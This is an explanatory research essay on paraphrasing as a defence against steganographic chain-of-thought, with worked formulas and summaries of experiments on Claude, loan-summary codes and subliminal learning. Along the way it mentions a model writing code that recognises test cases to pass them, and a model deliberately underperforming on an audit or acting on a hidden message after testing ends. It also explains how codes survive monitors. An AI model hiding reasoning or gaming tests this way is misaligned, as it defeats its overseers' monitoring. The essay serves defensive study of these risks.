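Unlike a watermark detector, a researcher who paraphrases a chain of thought has both versions of the text and the model that wrote the original. The researcher can test the paraphrase by having the model work from it. If the model still reaches the right answers, researchers assume the useful content survived. If it gets more answers wrong, they suspect the original wording carried something the paraphrase removed.

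### Judging a paraphrase by its use

Judging a paraphrase by task accuracy can catch errors that similarity scores miss. Suppose a paraphraser changes the subtotal in the reasoning about the seven tickets from 84 euros to 94. Embeddings respond weakly to changed numbers, so the similarity score will stay high. But a model that takes 10% off 94 will answer 84.60 instead of 75.60. Harmless rewording, such as "the tickets come to 84 euros" for "seven times 12 is 84", doesn't affect task accuracy.

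However, accuracy reflects only the content that the answer depends on. A model asked to write a program might reason that it will make the code recognise the test cases and return the expected results. If a paraphraser left out that sentence, the program might still pass every test. Accuracy would then be unchanged, even though the paraphrase had lost the sentence that a human monitor most needed to read.

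Task accuracy is also uninformative when the model can solve the problem without any written reasoning. A useful way to allow for this is to measure accuracy with no reasoning (A₀), with the original reasoning (A₁) and with the paraphrase (A₂), and compute

share of the benefit kept = (A₂ − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

If reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 28 to 43 percent and paraphrasing that reasoning lowers it to 40 percent, the model has kept 12 of the 15 points, or 80 percent of the benefit. If accuracy is nearly the same with and without reasoning, this percentage means little, and even a paraphrase that loses the meaning will seem to work.

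### What the inference assumes

To get from a change in accuracy to a conclusion about hidden signals, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The paraphrase keeps the content that the answer depends on.
2. The paraphrase breaks any code in the wording.
3. The model can use the paraphrase as easily as its own text.
4. The model needs the reasoning to reach the answer.

If all four hold, a fall in accuracy means the model relied on the wording, and steady accuracy means it didn't. If any of them fails, either result could have another explanation, as Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

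| Result | Conclusion if the premises hold | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | The model relied on the wording | The paraphrase lost content, or its style confused the model |
| Accuracy stays the same | The model did not rely on the wording | The code survived the paraphrase, or the model didn't need the reasoning |

A simple sum makes the difficulty clearer. Let H be the accuracy that the model owes to a hidden signal, b the share of that benefit the paraphrase destroys, C the cost of lost content and U the cost of an unfamiliar style. Then

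fall in accuracy = bH + C + U

A six-point fall in accuracy could come from a hidden signal that had added six points and that the paraphrase destroyed completely, or from two points of lost content and four of unfamiliar style, with no hidden signal. Accuracy alone can't separate these cases, so a good experiment needs another way to limit C and U and to show that b is large.

### A test on short chains of thought

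Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran an early version of the test on a 175-billion-parameter chat model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had reason to suspect hidden signals, because training that rewards correct answers while discouraging long or unwelcome reasoning could lead a model to encode useful information in its phrasing.

For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, the researchers collected 100 chains of thought, typically about four sentences long. A language model then reworded the opening of each chain: the first sentence alone, the first two, and so on. The researchers didn't show this model the question, to keep it from steering the reasoning toward the right answer. The original model continued from the reworded opening and chose an answer.

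Paraphrasing whole reasoning chains would have been too easy a test, because the last sentences usually state the answer and the paraphrase would include it.

Accuracy after the paraphrased openings closely matched accuracy after the originals on almost all question sets and at almost every length. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the benefit of reasoning was unlikely to come from information encoded in its phrasing.

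Reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA, a collection of algebra problems, but changed it by less than five points on each of the other seven question sets, leaving little benefit for a hidden signal to explain. On one set of school science questions, the model scored 96 percent with or without reasoning, so the test could hardly have detected a hidden signal there. The AQuA result is therefore the most informative of the eight.

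The design also let the model write the rest of the chain in its own words after the paraphrased opening, so it could have repeated any hidden step there. This matters less when the paraphrase covers most of the chain.

One of the published paraphrases loses part of the original meaning. In the original reasoning, "the only similarity" between light and sound is that both are waves. The paraphrase keeps the similarity but drops "only", which could matter in a question about what the two have in common. A change like this affects the results only if it leads the model to a different answer.

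### Measuring what gets through

Roger and Greenblatt tested the second premise more directly, by hiding known messages in answers and trying to read them after a paraphrase. Each test had four steps:

1. An encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrote the answer.
3. A decoder tried to recover the string from the rewrite.
4. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answer before and after the rewrite.

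The codes included the adapted watermarks, invented acronyms and a set of openings. The researchers could build them with programs that called language models as often as necessary, which probably made them stronger than any code a model of the time could have used while writing an answer. A defence that stops these codes should also stop weaker ones, but the researchers warn that it may not stop better codes that a more advanced model discovers during long training.

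They estimated how many bits got through from the share f of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly. For messages of n bits, and on the cautious assumption that a failed attempt recovers nothing,

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

where C is the capacity in bits per answer. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit message 5 percent of the time, C is about 1.2 bits. When n is large, C is roughly f × n, which here gives 1.5.

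Paraphrasing almost always reduced the capacity to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the codes that most damaged the quality of the answers carried more than 1 bit after paraphrasing.

The result depended on what the paraphraser tried to keep. One code had the model begin by mentioning its age, with a different age for each message. A paraphraser that keeps all the information in a text will keep the age too, so Roger and Greenblatt also tried one that saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it, which can drop the age. For this defence, a paraphrase therefore has the "same meaning" if it is as useful for the task. Keeping every stated fact is safer for a text with many unknown readers, but it would preserve this code. The headline figure also assumes that an evaluator penalises answers that look suspicious, such as those with unexplained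 acronyms.

Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is low enough depends on how much information a model has to hide. Identifying one of the 18 elections in the earlier experiment takes about 4.2 bits, and the opening sentence that stood for 1972 has 65 characters. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a sentence of that length could carry about 0.2 bits on average, so the code would be nearly useless. But the model used the year only to classify the user as liberal or conservative, which takes one bit. If the same rate held for a 100-kilobyte chain of thought, it could carry 300 bits, enough for about 70 election years.

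Roger and Greenblatt also checked that their paraphraser, GPT-3.5-Turbo, wasn't simply writing a new answer. On the mathematics problems, its paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. They also scored higher than new reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote after seeing GPT-4's final answer, so something from GPT-4's reasoning had survived. GPT-4 scored each text by comparing it with a reference answer, ignoring whether the final choice was correct. The scores therefore measure how good the text is as an answer, not whether a model could continue working from it.

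Reasoning on other tasks may be harder to paraphrase. For example, the order of two function calls in a program could carry a signal, but a weak paraphraser may be unable to determine whether swapping them would break the program. At 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output would have added about 5 percent to the cost and about 50 percent to the waiting time.

### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

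In 2025, Fabien Roger applied the idea to a reasoning model trained through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. This training rewards whatever leads to correct answers, so it could in principle teach a model a code that no human writer uses.

Roger took 10,000 chains of thought that an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written on mathematics problems, all leading to correct answers, and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of the base model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet before reinforcement learning, to imitate the original chains and another to imitate the paraphrases. Each copy then solved new problems without a paraphraser.

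If the reasoning model depended on a code that paraphrasing removed, only the copy trained on the original chains could learn it. The two copies had very similar accuracy on 1,500 attempts at problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Smaller base models did much worse overall, but training them on the original or paraphrased reasoning also made little difference.

This experiment meets the fourth premise far better than the 2023 test did. When Roger trained the base model to answer without reasoning, accuracy was more than 50 points lower. Training it to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering also gave poor results, so the benefit came from the content of the chains and not just from the extra computation.

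The published examples give less support to the first premise. In one, the model correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and checks the calculation. The paraphrase replaces "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong", which is false. Elsewhere, the paraphraser changes a sine of exactly ½ to "about" ½. The copy trained on paraphrases picked up the habit of declaring its work wrong. These changes did little harm to accuracy, presumably because the calculations were still there, but they would mislead someone reading the paraphrase to learn what the model believed.

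Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.6 and published the result in the system card, a report released with the model in February 2026. The researchers used 11,000 mathematics transcripts and a paraphraser based on Claude Sonnet 4, with new instructions that made it copy long passages less often. They tested the two trained copies on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition for school students, with 16 attempts at each question. The two copies again performed very similarly.

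The experiment used a version of Opus 4.6 from before the end of training. Anthropic expects the released model to give similar results, because most of the reinforcement learning was already done and a code would probably develop gradually. That is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test whether codes develop gradually.

The system card concludes that information lost in the paraphrase did not contribute meaningfully to performance, which follows directly from the result. It also concludes that most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning is probably understandable to people. The second conclusion also assumes that the paraphraser would have removed most of what people can't understand.

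Anwar and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

### When steady accuracy proves little

Readers of Roger's study asked how to tell whether a model used no hidden code or the paraphrase had failed to remove one. For instance, a paraphraser might turn every numbered list into a bulleted one. If the numbered lists had carried a signal, the bulleted lists would carry it too, and a model trained on the paraphrases could learn the new version of the code.

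Roger accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely to explain the result. The paraphraser had instructions to standardise the style, and its word choices were partly random, so it shouldn't have replaced each pattern consistently with another. Another reader worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share a code with its successor and preserve it. Roger thought this would be very surprising but agreed that other paraphrasers were worth trying.

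Roger also estimated a rough upper limit on how much accuracy a hidden signal could add. If the paraphrase broke at least 20 percent of the connection between wording patterns and later reasoning, and accuracy fell in proportion, the signal could add at most five times the observed difference between the two copies. Roger put this limit at about seven points, which is small compared with the 50 or more that reasoning contributed. A difference of five points in a future model would be much more worrying, because the same calculation would allow a hidden signal worth 25 points.

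This is a sensible way to reason about an imperfect paraphraser, but the limit is less firm than it looks. The 20 percent is a judgement based on reading the paraphrases, and a code that repeats its message could lose a fifth of its patterns and still be just as useful. Each accuracy also has a standard error of about one point. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, or about seven after multiplying by five. The uncertainty should be somewhat smaller because both copies answered the same questions.

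Steady accuracy after paraphrasing is stronger evidence against a hidden code when the paraphrase was more likely to break one. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model relies on a code, and that accuracy always holds steady when it doesn't. If the paraphrase had a 90 percent chance of exposing a code by lowering accuracy, steady accuracy reduces the researcher's estimate to about 1 percent. If the paraphrase had only a 30 percent chance, the estimate falls to about 7 percent.

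Anwar and colleagues planted hidden signals to estimate how well paraphrasing disrupts them. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and to accept or reject applicants from the summaries. In this artificial task, the correct decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The summaries never stated the nationality, but signalled it through formatting or wording. A model could get about 70 percent of the decisions right without the signal, and got all of them right with it.

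The researchers compared two paraphrasers. They gave the gentle one instructions adapted from Roger's and told the aggressive one to disrupt every possible signal in formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows the share of correct decisions after each paraphrase.

| Signal | No paraphrase | Gentle paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
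| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |

The gentle paraphraser fully removed only one of these simple signals. Its versions still shared many phrases with the originals. Depending on the signal, 27 to 54 percent of the pairs of neighbouring words were new, compared with 68 to 84 percent for the aggressive paraphraser.

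Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the 38 percent score suggests that the paraphraser often swapped the two words and the model decoded the signal backwards. A model trained on the paraphrases could learn the reversed code, much as Roger's reader feared with lists.

A signal carried by the content itself can survive a rewrite that preserves the content, however good the paraphraser is.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately planted clear, simple signals. They acknowledge that signals that develop during training may be messier and easier to disrupt, and that mathematical reasoning may offer fewer places to hide one than a loan summary. They also used a different paraphraser from Anthropic's. Their results therefore don't show that a code survived in the Claude experiments, but they do mean that a paraphraser needs testing before anyone relies on it. Anthropic could plant a known code in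 some of the reasoning chains, paraphrase them and check whether a model trained on the result can still use the code.

### When a fall in accuracy proves little

A more natural test would paraphrase each paragraph of a model's reasoning as soon as the model writes it and have the model continue from the new version. A hidden note would then disappear before the model could use it. Several readers asked Roger why the study hadn't done this.

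Roger had tried something similar and found that it confused the model. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing them, cut its accuracy on MATH by 7 percent. A researcher who had paraphrased each block and seen the same fall might have taken it as evidence of a hidden code. In the earlier sum, the whole loss belongs to U, the accuracy lost because the format is unfamiliar.

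The obvious control is to compare paraphrased blocks with unparaphrased blocks in the same format. Roger also suggested first training the model on reasoning in which some blocks are already paraphrased, so that the paraphrased style is familiar. But this weakens the second premise, because the model could then learn to read whatever part of a code survives paraphrasing. Repeated paraphrasing could also distort ordinary reasoning, just as it distorted text in the experiments where models reworded it many times.

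Training on complete paraphrases, as Roger and Anthropic did, avoids interrupting the model, but the paraphrases may still be harder for the base model to imitate if their style was rare in its earlier training data. Roger tried to prevent this by asking for ordinary English and standard mathematical notation. When the paraphraser worked on separate pieces of each chain, which made the style less consistent, the trained copies did slightly worse.

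Deleting words at random gave a similarly unclear result. On one of the smaller base models, removing 5 percent of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and removing 20 percent reduced it much more. Accuracy would fall this way if the deletions broke a fragile code, but also if they made the reasoning hard to follow. The losses were about the same whether Roger deleted words from the originals or from the paraphrases, which fits better with the reasoning becoming hard to follow, unless the paraphrases still contained the code.

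Lost content is the other cause of a fall that doesn't involve a hidden signal. Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare 600 summaries with their paraphrases for each paraphraser. It judged that the gentle paraphraser preserved the content in 97 percent of cases and the aggressive one in 84 percent. The aggressive paraphraser changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses, making them 12 times as large, and changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

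They then measured the damage on 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden signal. The aggressive paraphrase lowered the overall share of correct decisions only from 69 to 66 percent. But the share fell from 67 to 59 percent for applications the model should have rejected, and rose from 71 to 74 percent for those it should have accepted. The paraphrases had blurred or dropped the high expenses and other bad news that should have led to a rejection. Most of this is not visible in the overall average, so researchers who use task accuracy should also report it separately for different kinds of problem.

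In these tests, one paraphraser disrupted the signals but damaged the content. The other kept the content but also most of the signals. A checker that compares names, numbers and units one by one could reject the worst paraphrases, so researchers could safely use a more aggressive paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues prefer to diagnose hidden signals without paraphrasing. They propose a formal measure of hidden information that compares how much a text helps models that can read the signal with how much it helps models that can't.

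### How likely a hidden code is in the first place

When the test is weaker, the conclusion depends more on how plausible a code was beforehand. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models learn to hide a message they already know more readily than they learn to carry out reasoning in a hidden form. The paper reports no known earlier demonstration of a model that reasons in a hidden form while its text looks innocent. In the best earlier result it cites, a model kept track of a value with two possible states through a few updates.

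This makes the simplest explanation of the Claude results more likely, which is that the models weren't using a code in their wording to solve mathematics problems. Those problems usually take many steps that depend on earlier ones, so a code would have to carry more than an occasional hidden message.

The evidence is weaker for other kinds of task. One reader pointed out that a model has little reason to disguise its reasoning about mathematics unless training penalises long answers, and the chains in Roger's study had a generous length limit. Roger replied that mathematics was still worth testing, because companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on it and English may be inefficient for calculation, but agreed that testing a model trained with penalties for the explicit content of its reasoning would be more interesting.

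Anthropic tried to avoid such penalties with Opus 4.6, although a technical error let the reasoning's content affect the reward in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes. The results for Claude therefore come from models trained under relatively little pressure to hide their reasoning, and are weak evidence about a model that has learned to produce reasoning that passes a monitor.

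## Detecting hidden messages by rewriting the text

A developer who paraphrases all of a model's reasoning may destroy a hidden message without learning that it existed. That may stop the message from having any effect, but the developer would want to know about it when deciding whether to keep using the model. Detection also requires a more faithful paraphrase than removal does. When the aim is only to remove messages, the paraphrase can lose a little content as long as the answers stay good enough. In detection, that loss can be mistaken for the loss of a hidden message.

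### The active warden

Researchers often describe the problem with a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two prisoners plan an escape by letter, and a warden reads everything they send. A passive warden can only judge whether the letters look suspicious, while an active warden may also change them before passing them on. Without a limit on the changes, an active warden could deliver blank pages, so the theory requires the changed letter to stay close to the original.

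In 2003, Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan turned this into a mathematical game, which Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, restate and extend. A hider changes an ordinary text s into x, which carries the message. The warden changes x into y. The receiver, who shares a secret key with the hider, tries to read the message from y. A distortion function gives the cost of each change, and the cost for a text of n symbols is the average over its symbols:

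d(x, y) = (1/n) Σᵢ d(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Both players have a distortion limit, which caps the expected cost of their changes:

hider: E[d₁(s, x)] ≤ D₁

warden: E[d₂(x, y)] ≤ D₂

The hider chooses a coding method Q that gets as much as possible past the warden, who then chooses the most damaging attack A. The capacity, in bits per symbol, is

C = max over Q, min over A, of [I(U; Y | K) − I(U; S | K)]

Here U is the signal that encodes the message, K is the key, S is the ordinary text, and Y is the received text. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity provides about another. The first term measures how much of the signal the receiver can recover, and the second is the number of bits lost by fitting the signal to the ordinary text.

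A passive warden is the case D₂ = 0. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) proves that if the warden is passive and the hider has no distortion limit but must produce text with the usual statistics, the capacity equals the entropy of ordinary text. For example, if a text has 100 places where either of two synonyms would do, and writers normally pick each half the time, the hider can send 100 bits. If an active warden can change up to 10 percent of these words, with each swap counting as a distortion of 1, random swaps at that rate reduce the capacity to about 0.53 bits per place, or 53 bits in all.

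If d measures meaning instead of wording, swapping two true synonyms does not increase d, so the warden can choose all 100 words again at random and no message gets through. The result therefore depends heavily on what d measures, which users of the theory must choose themselves.

For sound and images, engineers often measure distortion as the squared difference between two signals, and for discrete symbols they use the fraction of positions that differ. Neither works well for language. Changing "4" to "14" in "The clinic will not reopen before 4 May" alters one word in eight, a distortion of 0.125. "Until 4 May, the clinic will remain shut" also has eight words, but it differs from the original at every position, so its distortion is 1. With a limit of 0.2, the warden could falsify the date but could not use this paraphrase.

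Huo and Xiang address this by grouping symbols into classes of synonyms and adding separate limits on changes of meaning. If the limit allows no changes of class, the warden can only swap synonyms. In their model, the hider puts the message into the sequence of classes, so this warden cannot disturb it. For the same reason, a signal carried by a text's content survives a faithful paraphrase.

However, their model assigns each symbol to exactly one class regardless of context, so "bank" would mean the same thing in a sentence about a river as in one about a cheque. It also adds up changes of meaning symbol by symbol, so dropping a "not" from a long text counts as a small change. Huo and Xiang don't prescribe a particular measure of semantic distortion, but they suggest that distances between a trained network's internal features could serve in practice. For text, such a measure would miss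 the same changes of meaning that embeddings miss.

The limits also apply only on average. In the original game, the warden treats each symbol independently, so the distortion of a long text is almost always close to its average. A warden who handles whole letters could leave 19 out of 20 unchanged and completely rewrite the other, for an average distortion of 0.05. *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) discusses the same problem for the hider's limit. It suggests counting any distortion above the limit as a failure and capping the probability of failure.

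### Why ordinary-looking text proves little

A passive warden needs to know how far message-carrying text differs from ordinary text. In research on steganography in text, or linguistic steganography, the classic measure is Christian Cachin's, which uses relative entropy:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of a text x in ordinary writing, and Q(x) is its probability when the writer is hiding a message. If the divergence between P and Q is 0, the two kinds of text have identical statistics.

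Suppose a sender writes "start" for 0 and "begin" for 1, while ordinary writers choose "start" 80 percent of the time. A random message makes the sender use each word half the time, which gives a relative entropy of 0.28 bits per choice, and a warden who reads enough letters will notice. A more careful code can make "start" come up 80 percent of the time and still carry up to 0.72 bits per choice. The relative entropy is then 0, so no statistical test of the letters can reveal the message. Anwar and colleagues say that language models make such codes increasingly practical.

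For real texts, researchers usually train a classifier to distinguish text with hidden messages from ordinary text, or ask a language model whether a text looks suspicious. All these methods measure how closely a text resembles typical writing, not whether it keeps the original's meaning. "The clinic will reopen on 12 June" is a typical notice, but it's wrong if the clinic said 4 May. "Reopening of the clinic prior to 4 May shall not occur" is accurate but unusually worded. Some hiding methods also have no original text to preserve, because the sender writes a new text around the message.

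To check a model's reasoning for hidden messages, the tester needs examples of ordinary reasoning to compare it with, but can't collect them without already knowing which examples contain hidden messages. Wording isn't a reliable guide, because strange wording may be a harmless result of training and a hidden message may look entirely normal. Another model's reasoning won't work as a substitute, because models differ in how they normally write.

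### Comparing what two readers can do

A warden who can't find anything odd in a letter can still watch what the prisoners do after reading it. The experiments on Claude's reasoning used this idea when they compared models trained on original and paraphrased text. If A is the share of problems a receiver solves, the comparison is

paraphrase gap = A(original) − A(paraphrase)

Anwar and colleagues compare two readers of the same text instead. The receiver may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt an auditing task, such as answering a question, with and without the text Z. The benefit of Z to a reader is

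I = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

where U is the best average score that the reader can reach. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two benefits:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

The normalised gap is Δ divided by the receiver's benefit. It is 0 if the text helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips in code. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, while another could also use "East" and "West". With the four-codeword model as the receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the codewords and 0.29 when it knew "Sun" and "Moon". Giving a sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap, because it worked out the code more often. Such codes can also arise without anyone designing them. *Large language models can learn and generalize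 steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* found that models penalised for using certain strings learn to substitute others.

The researchers then used the gap to train a paraphraser, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it when the receiver's answer changed. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden content readable to the sentinel. This helps a monitor more than erasing the code would, because the monitor can read what the model had hidden.

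The gap also detected signals that paraphrasing had failed to remove. In one version of the loan experiment, summaries presented education and occupation as strengths for English applicants and the same kinds of facts as weaknesses for Welsh applicants. Neither paraphraser weakened this signal, so comparing accuracy before and after paraphrasing would have missed it. The receiver still outperformed the sentinel by 28 percentage points.

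A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone intended to hide something, since the sentinel may just be worse at reading the text. When the code was in the headings, the sentinel got only 48 percent of the loan decisions right, which gave a gap of 52 points. The summaries were longer and more hesitant than the ones the sentinel had learned from. When it was asked to rewrite each summary in its own style first, it got 65 percent right, and the gap shrank to 35 points. The paraphrase made the measurement more accurate by removing an irrelevant difference in style.

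The auditing task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in some mathematical reasoning but left the digits alone. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the problem, but much larger when the task was to tell whether the model had mentioned being tested. A tester who chooses the wrong task can therefore miss a message completely. A receiver could also hide its advantage by deliberately doing badly on the test, or act on the message only after the test is over.

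### Two causes of the same gap

An invented example shows how a lossy paraphrase can look like the removal of a hidden message. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a set of problems with its original reasoning, 78 percent with a paraphrase of it, and 50 percent with no reasoning. In case A, the reasoning contains a code that raises the score by 12 percentage points, and the paraphrase removes the code and nothing else. In case B, there is no code, but the paraphrase changes numbers that the model needs.

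| Measurement | A: hidden code, faithful paraphrase | B: no code, lossy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver with the original | 90% | 90% |
| Receiver with the paraphrase | 78% | 78% |
| Paraphrase gap | 12 points | 12 points |
| Sentinel with the original | 78% | 90% |
| Sentinel with the paraphrase | 78% | 78% |
| Sentinel's loss from paraphrasing | 0 points | 12 points |
| Steganographic gap on the original | 12 points | 0 points |

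The receiver's results are identical in the two cases, so a sentinel that works from both the original and the paraphrase serves as a control. The sentinel also loses accuracy if the paraphrase destroyed ordinary content, but not if it destroyed only a code that the sentinel couldn't read. Subtracting the sentinel's loss from the receiver's leaves 12 points in case A and none in case B.

The subtraction is fair only if both readers rely equally on the lost content. It also needs a large enough sample. With 1,000 separate problems for each of the four measurements, the remaining difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 12-point difference would be hard to explain by chance. With 100 problems for each, the standard error is about 8 points, and the same result would be inconclusive.

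Another control is to paraphrase text known to contain no code, as Anwar and colleagues did with their loan summaries. A developer investigating a model's own reasoning usually has no sample that is certain to be clean, so the sentinel is the more useful control.

### Subliminal learning

Some signals affect a model only after training, and nobody needs to have encoded them on purpose. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, removed any output that referred to the trait, and trained a student model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training. Number sequences from a teacher trained to misbehave also passed on broader harmful behaviour, even after the researchers filtered out numbers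 with negative associations.

The signal is in which numbers the teacher tends to produce across thousands of examples, so a filter based on meaning can't find it. A sequence such as "845, 778, 982" contains no reference to owls, and a person or model judging each example by its content would be right to pass it.

Gisler, He and Qiu (*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, 2026) tested whether ordinary prose can carry such a signal when its meaning is fixed. They asked two versions of GPT-4.1 nano, one instructed to love a particular animal and one neutral, to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A model judge scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and they kept only those above 0.95. A second judge rejected about 2 percent of those it checked. They then trained new copies of the same model, each on 10,000 paraphrases from one of the two versions.

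The table compares students of the animal-loving teachers with students of the neutral one. The last column shows the results when the teachers paraphrased insults about their own favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies.

| Teacher's favourite | Increase from unrelated sentences | Increase from insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
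| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | – |

Paraphrases that passed a strict test of meaning still carried the teacher's trait. For dolphins and eagles, the two animals tested both ways, sentences that insulted the animal passed on the preference about as strongly as sentences unrelated to the animal. Among the dolphin sentences they checked, the researchers found only seven paraphrases that softened the insults without the judges catching it. People didn't check the paraphrases systematically, so small shifts in meaning remain possible.

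These results matter for the paraphrase defence because the signal came from the paraphraser itself. Rewriting a text replaces the original writer's habits with the paraphraser's, so the paraphraser needs to be trustworthy as well as accurate.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction. The shift slightly changes all the teacher's choices, including which numbers it writes, and a student trained to imitate those choices acquires a similar shift. When the researchers undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. A different model represents the same concept in another direction, so training it on the same numbers may not pass on the preference for cats.

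This fits the finding that transfer works best when teacher and student share a base model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that transfer also occurs between different models when the training questions cover many subjects.

These results may be limited in two ways. Blank and colleagues found the effect only when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, not the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) puts the same limitation in its title. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear which method produced the GPT-4.1 results. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls more often may have learned the concept of owls without a preference for them.

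### Paraphrasing the training data

Earlier studies disagreed about whether paraphrasing the training data blocks subliminal learning. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tried three ways of paraphrasing it. They told a Qwen model, the teacher, to love owls, wolves or elephants and had it answer chat questions and olympiad mathematics problems. They removed any answers that hinted at the animal, then trained a Llama model on the rest. The same Llama model, without the instruction about animals, paraphrased the answers.

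| What the paraphraser rewrote | Student names the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| Only the questions | 22% | 78% |
| The answers, in short chunks | 11% | 73% |
| The answers, each in one pass | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting whole answers nearly eliminated the preference, reducing it from 34 to 5 percent, but also lowered accuracy in mathematics by 24 points. Many of those paraphrases were much shorter than the originals, so they had lost content as well as wording. It's therefore impossible to tell how much of the drop in preference came from rewording and how much from training on less text. Rewriting in chunks is a fairer test of rewording. It removed about two thirds of the preference and lowered accuracy in mathematics by four points.

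Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found that students still acquired the trait in many tests despite paraphrasing. However, they reworded only the instructions around each problem, such as where to put the final answer, and left the teacher's reasoning unchanged. Their results show that this light paraphrasing is unreliable, but the study didn't test whether a thorough rewrite of the reasoning would work.

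Changing how the student is trained can work better than changing the text. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised the student for moving away from its original behaviour early in training. Across five small models trained on mathematical reasoning, the penalty cut the average increase in the trait from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points and kept nearly all the improvement in mathematics. Prasanna and colleagues reduced the preference from 34 to 2 percent by training on 1,000 examples 16 times instead of 16,000 examples once, with no loss in mathematics performance. Neither method requires anyone to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

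To detect a trait in training data, a tester has to train a student on the data, because reading it has no immediate effect that a sentinel could be compared on. The neutral teacher in Gisler and colleagues' experiment replaces the sentinel as the control. Two students learn from paraphrases of the same sentences, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the teacher's instructions. The tester still has to ask about the right trait, because students that differ only in their opinion of dolphins will look the same on an arithmetic test.

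## Edits that the law treats as leaving meaning intact

A researcher can test what a paraphrase has lost by running an experiment on both versions, but a company whose software polishes customers' letters may have to decide millions of times a day whether the result needs a mark. The EU's AI Act offers only half a sentence of guidance on that decision.

### Two exceptions in half a sentence

Article 50(2), which the European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces in full, lifts the marking duty "to the extent" that an AI system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" (the editing exception) or does not substantially alter "the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics ..." (the alteration exception). A further exception, unrelated to meaning, covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

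Because of the words "to the extent", the exemption applies to individual tasks rather than to whole products. If a chatbot corrects a user's spelling and then writes a poem, only the poem needs a mark. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that a system that can generate text may still leave its minor alterations unmarked.

Whether the editing exception applies depends on the kind of task. The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. This means removing obvious errors, fitting the text to layout or accessibility requirements, or following a sector's customs.

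The alteration exception depends on how the output compares with the input, and its wording is ambiguous. It could require that both the data and the semantics stay substantially the same, that at least one of them does, or that the semantics do regardless of the data. The table applies all three readings to the notice "The clinic will not reopen before 4 May", treating the words as the data.

| Edit | Words substantially altered? | Meaning substantially altered? | Neither may change | One may change | Only meaning counts |
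|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake corrected | No | No | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Translated into French | Yes | No | Mark | Exempt | Exempt |
| "Not" deleted | No | Yes | Mark | Exempt | Mark |
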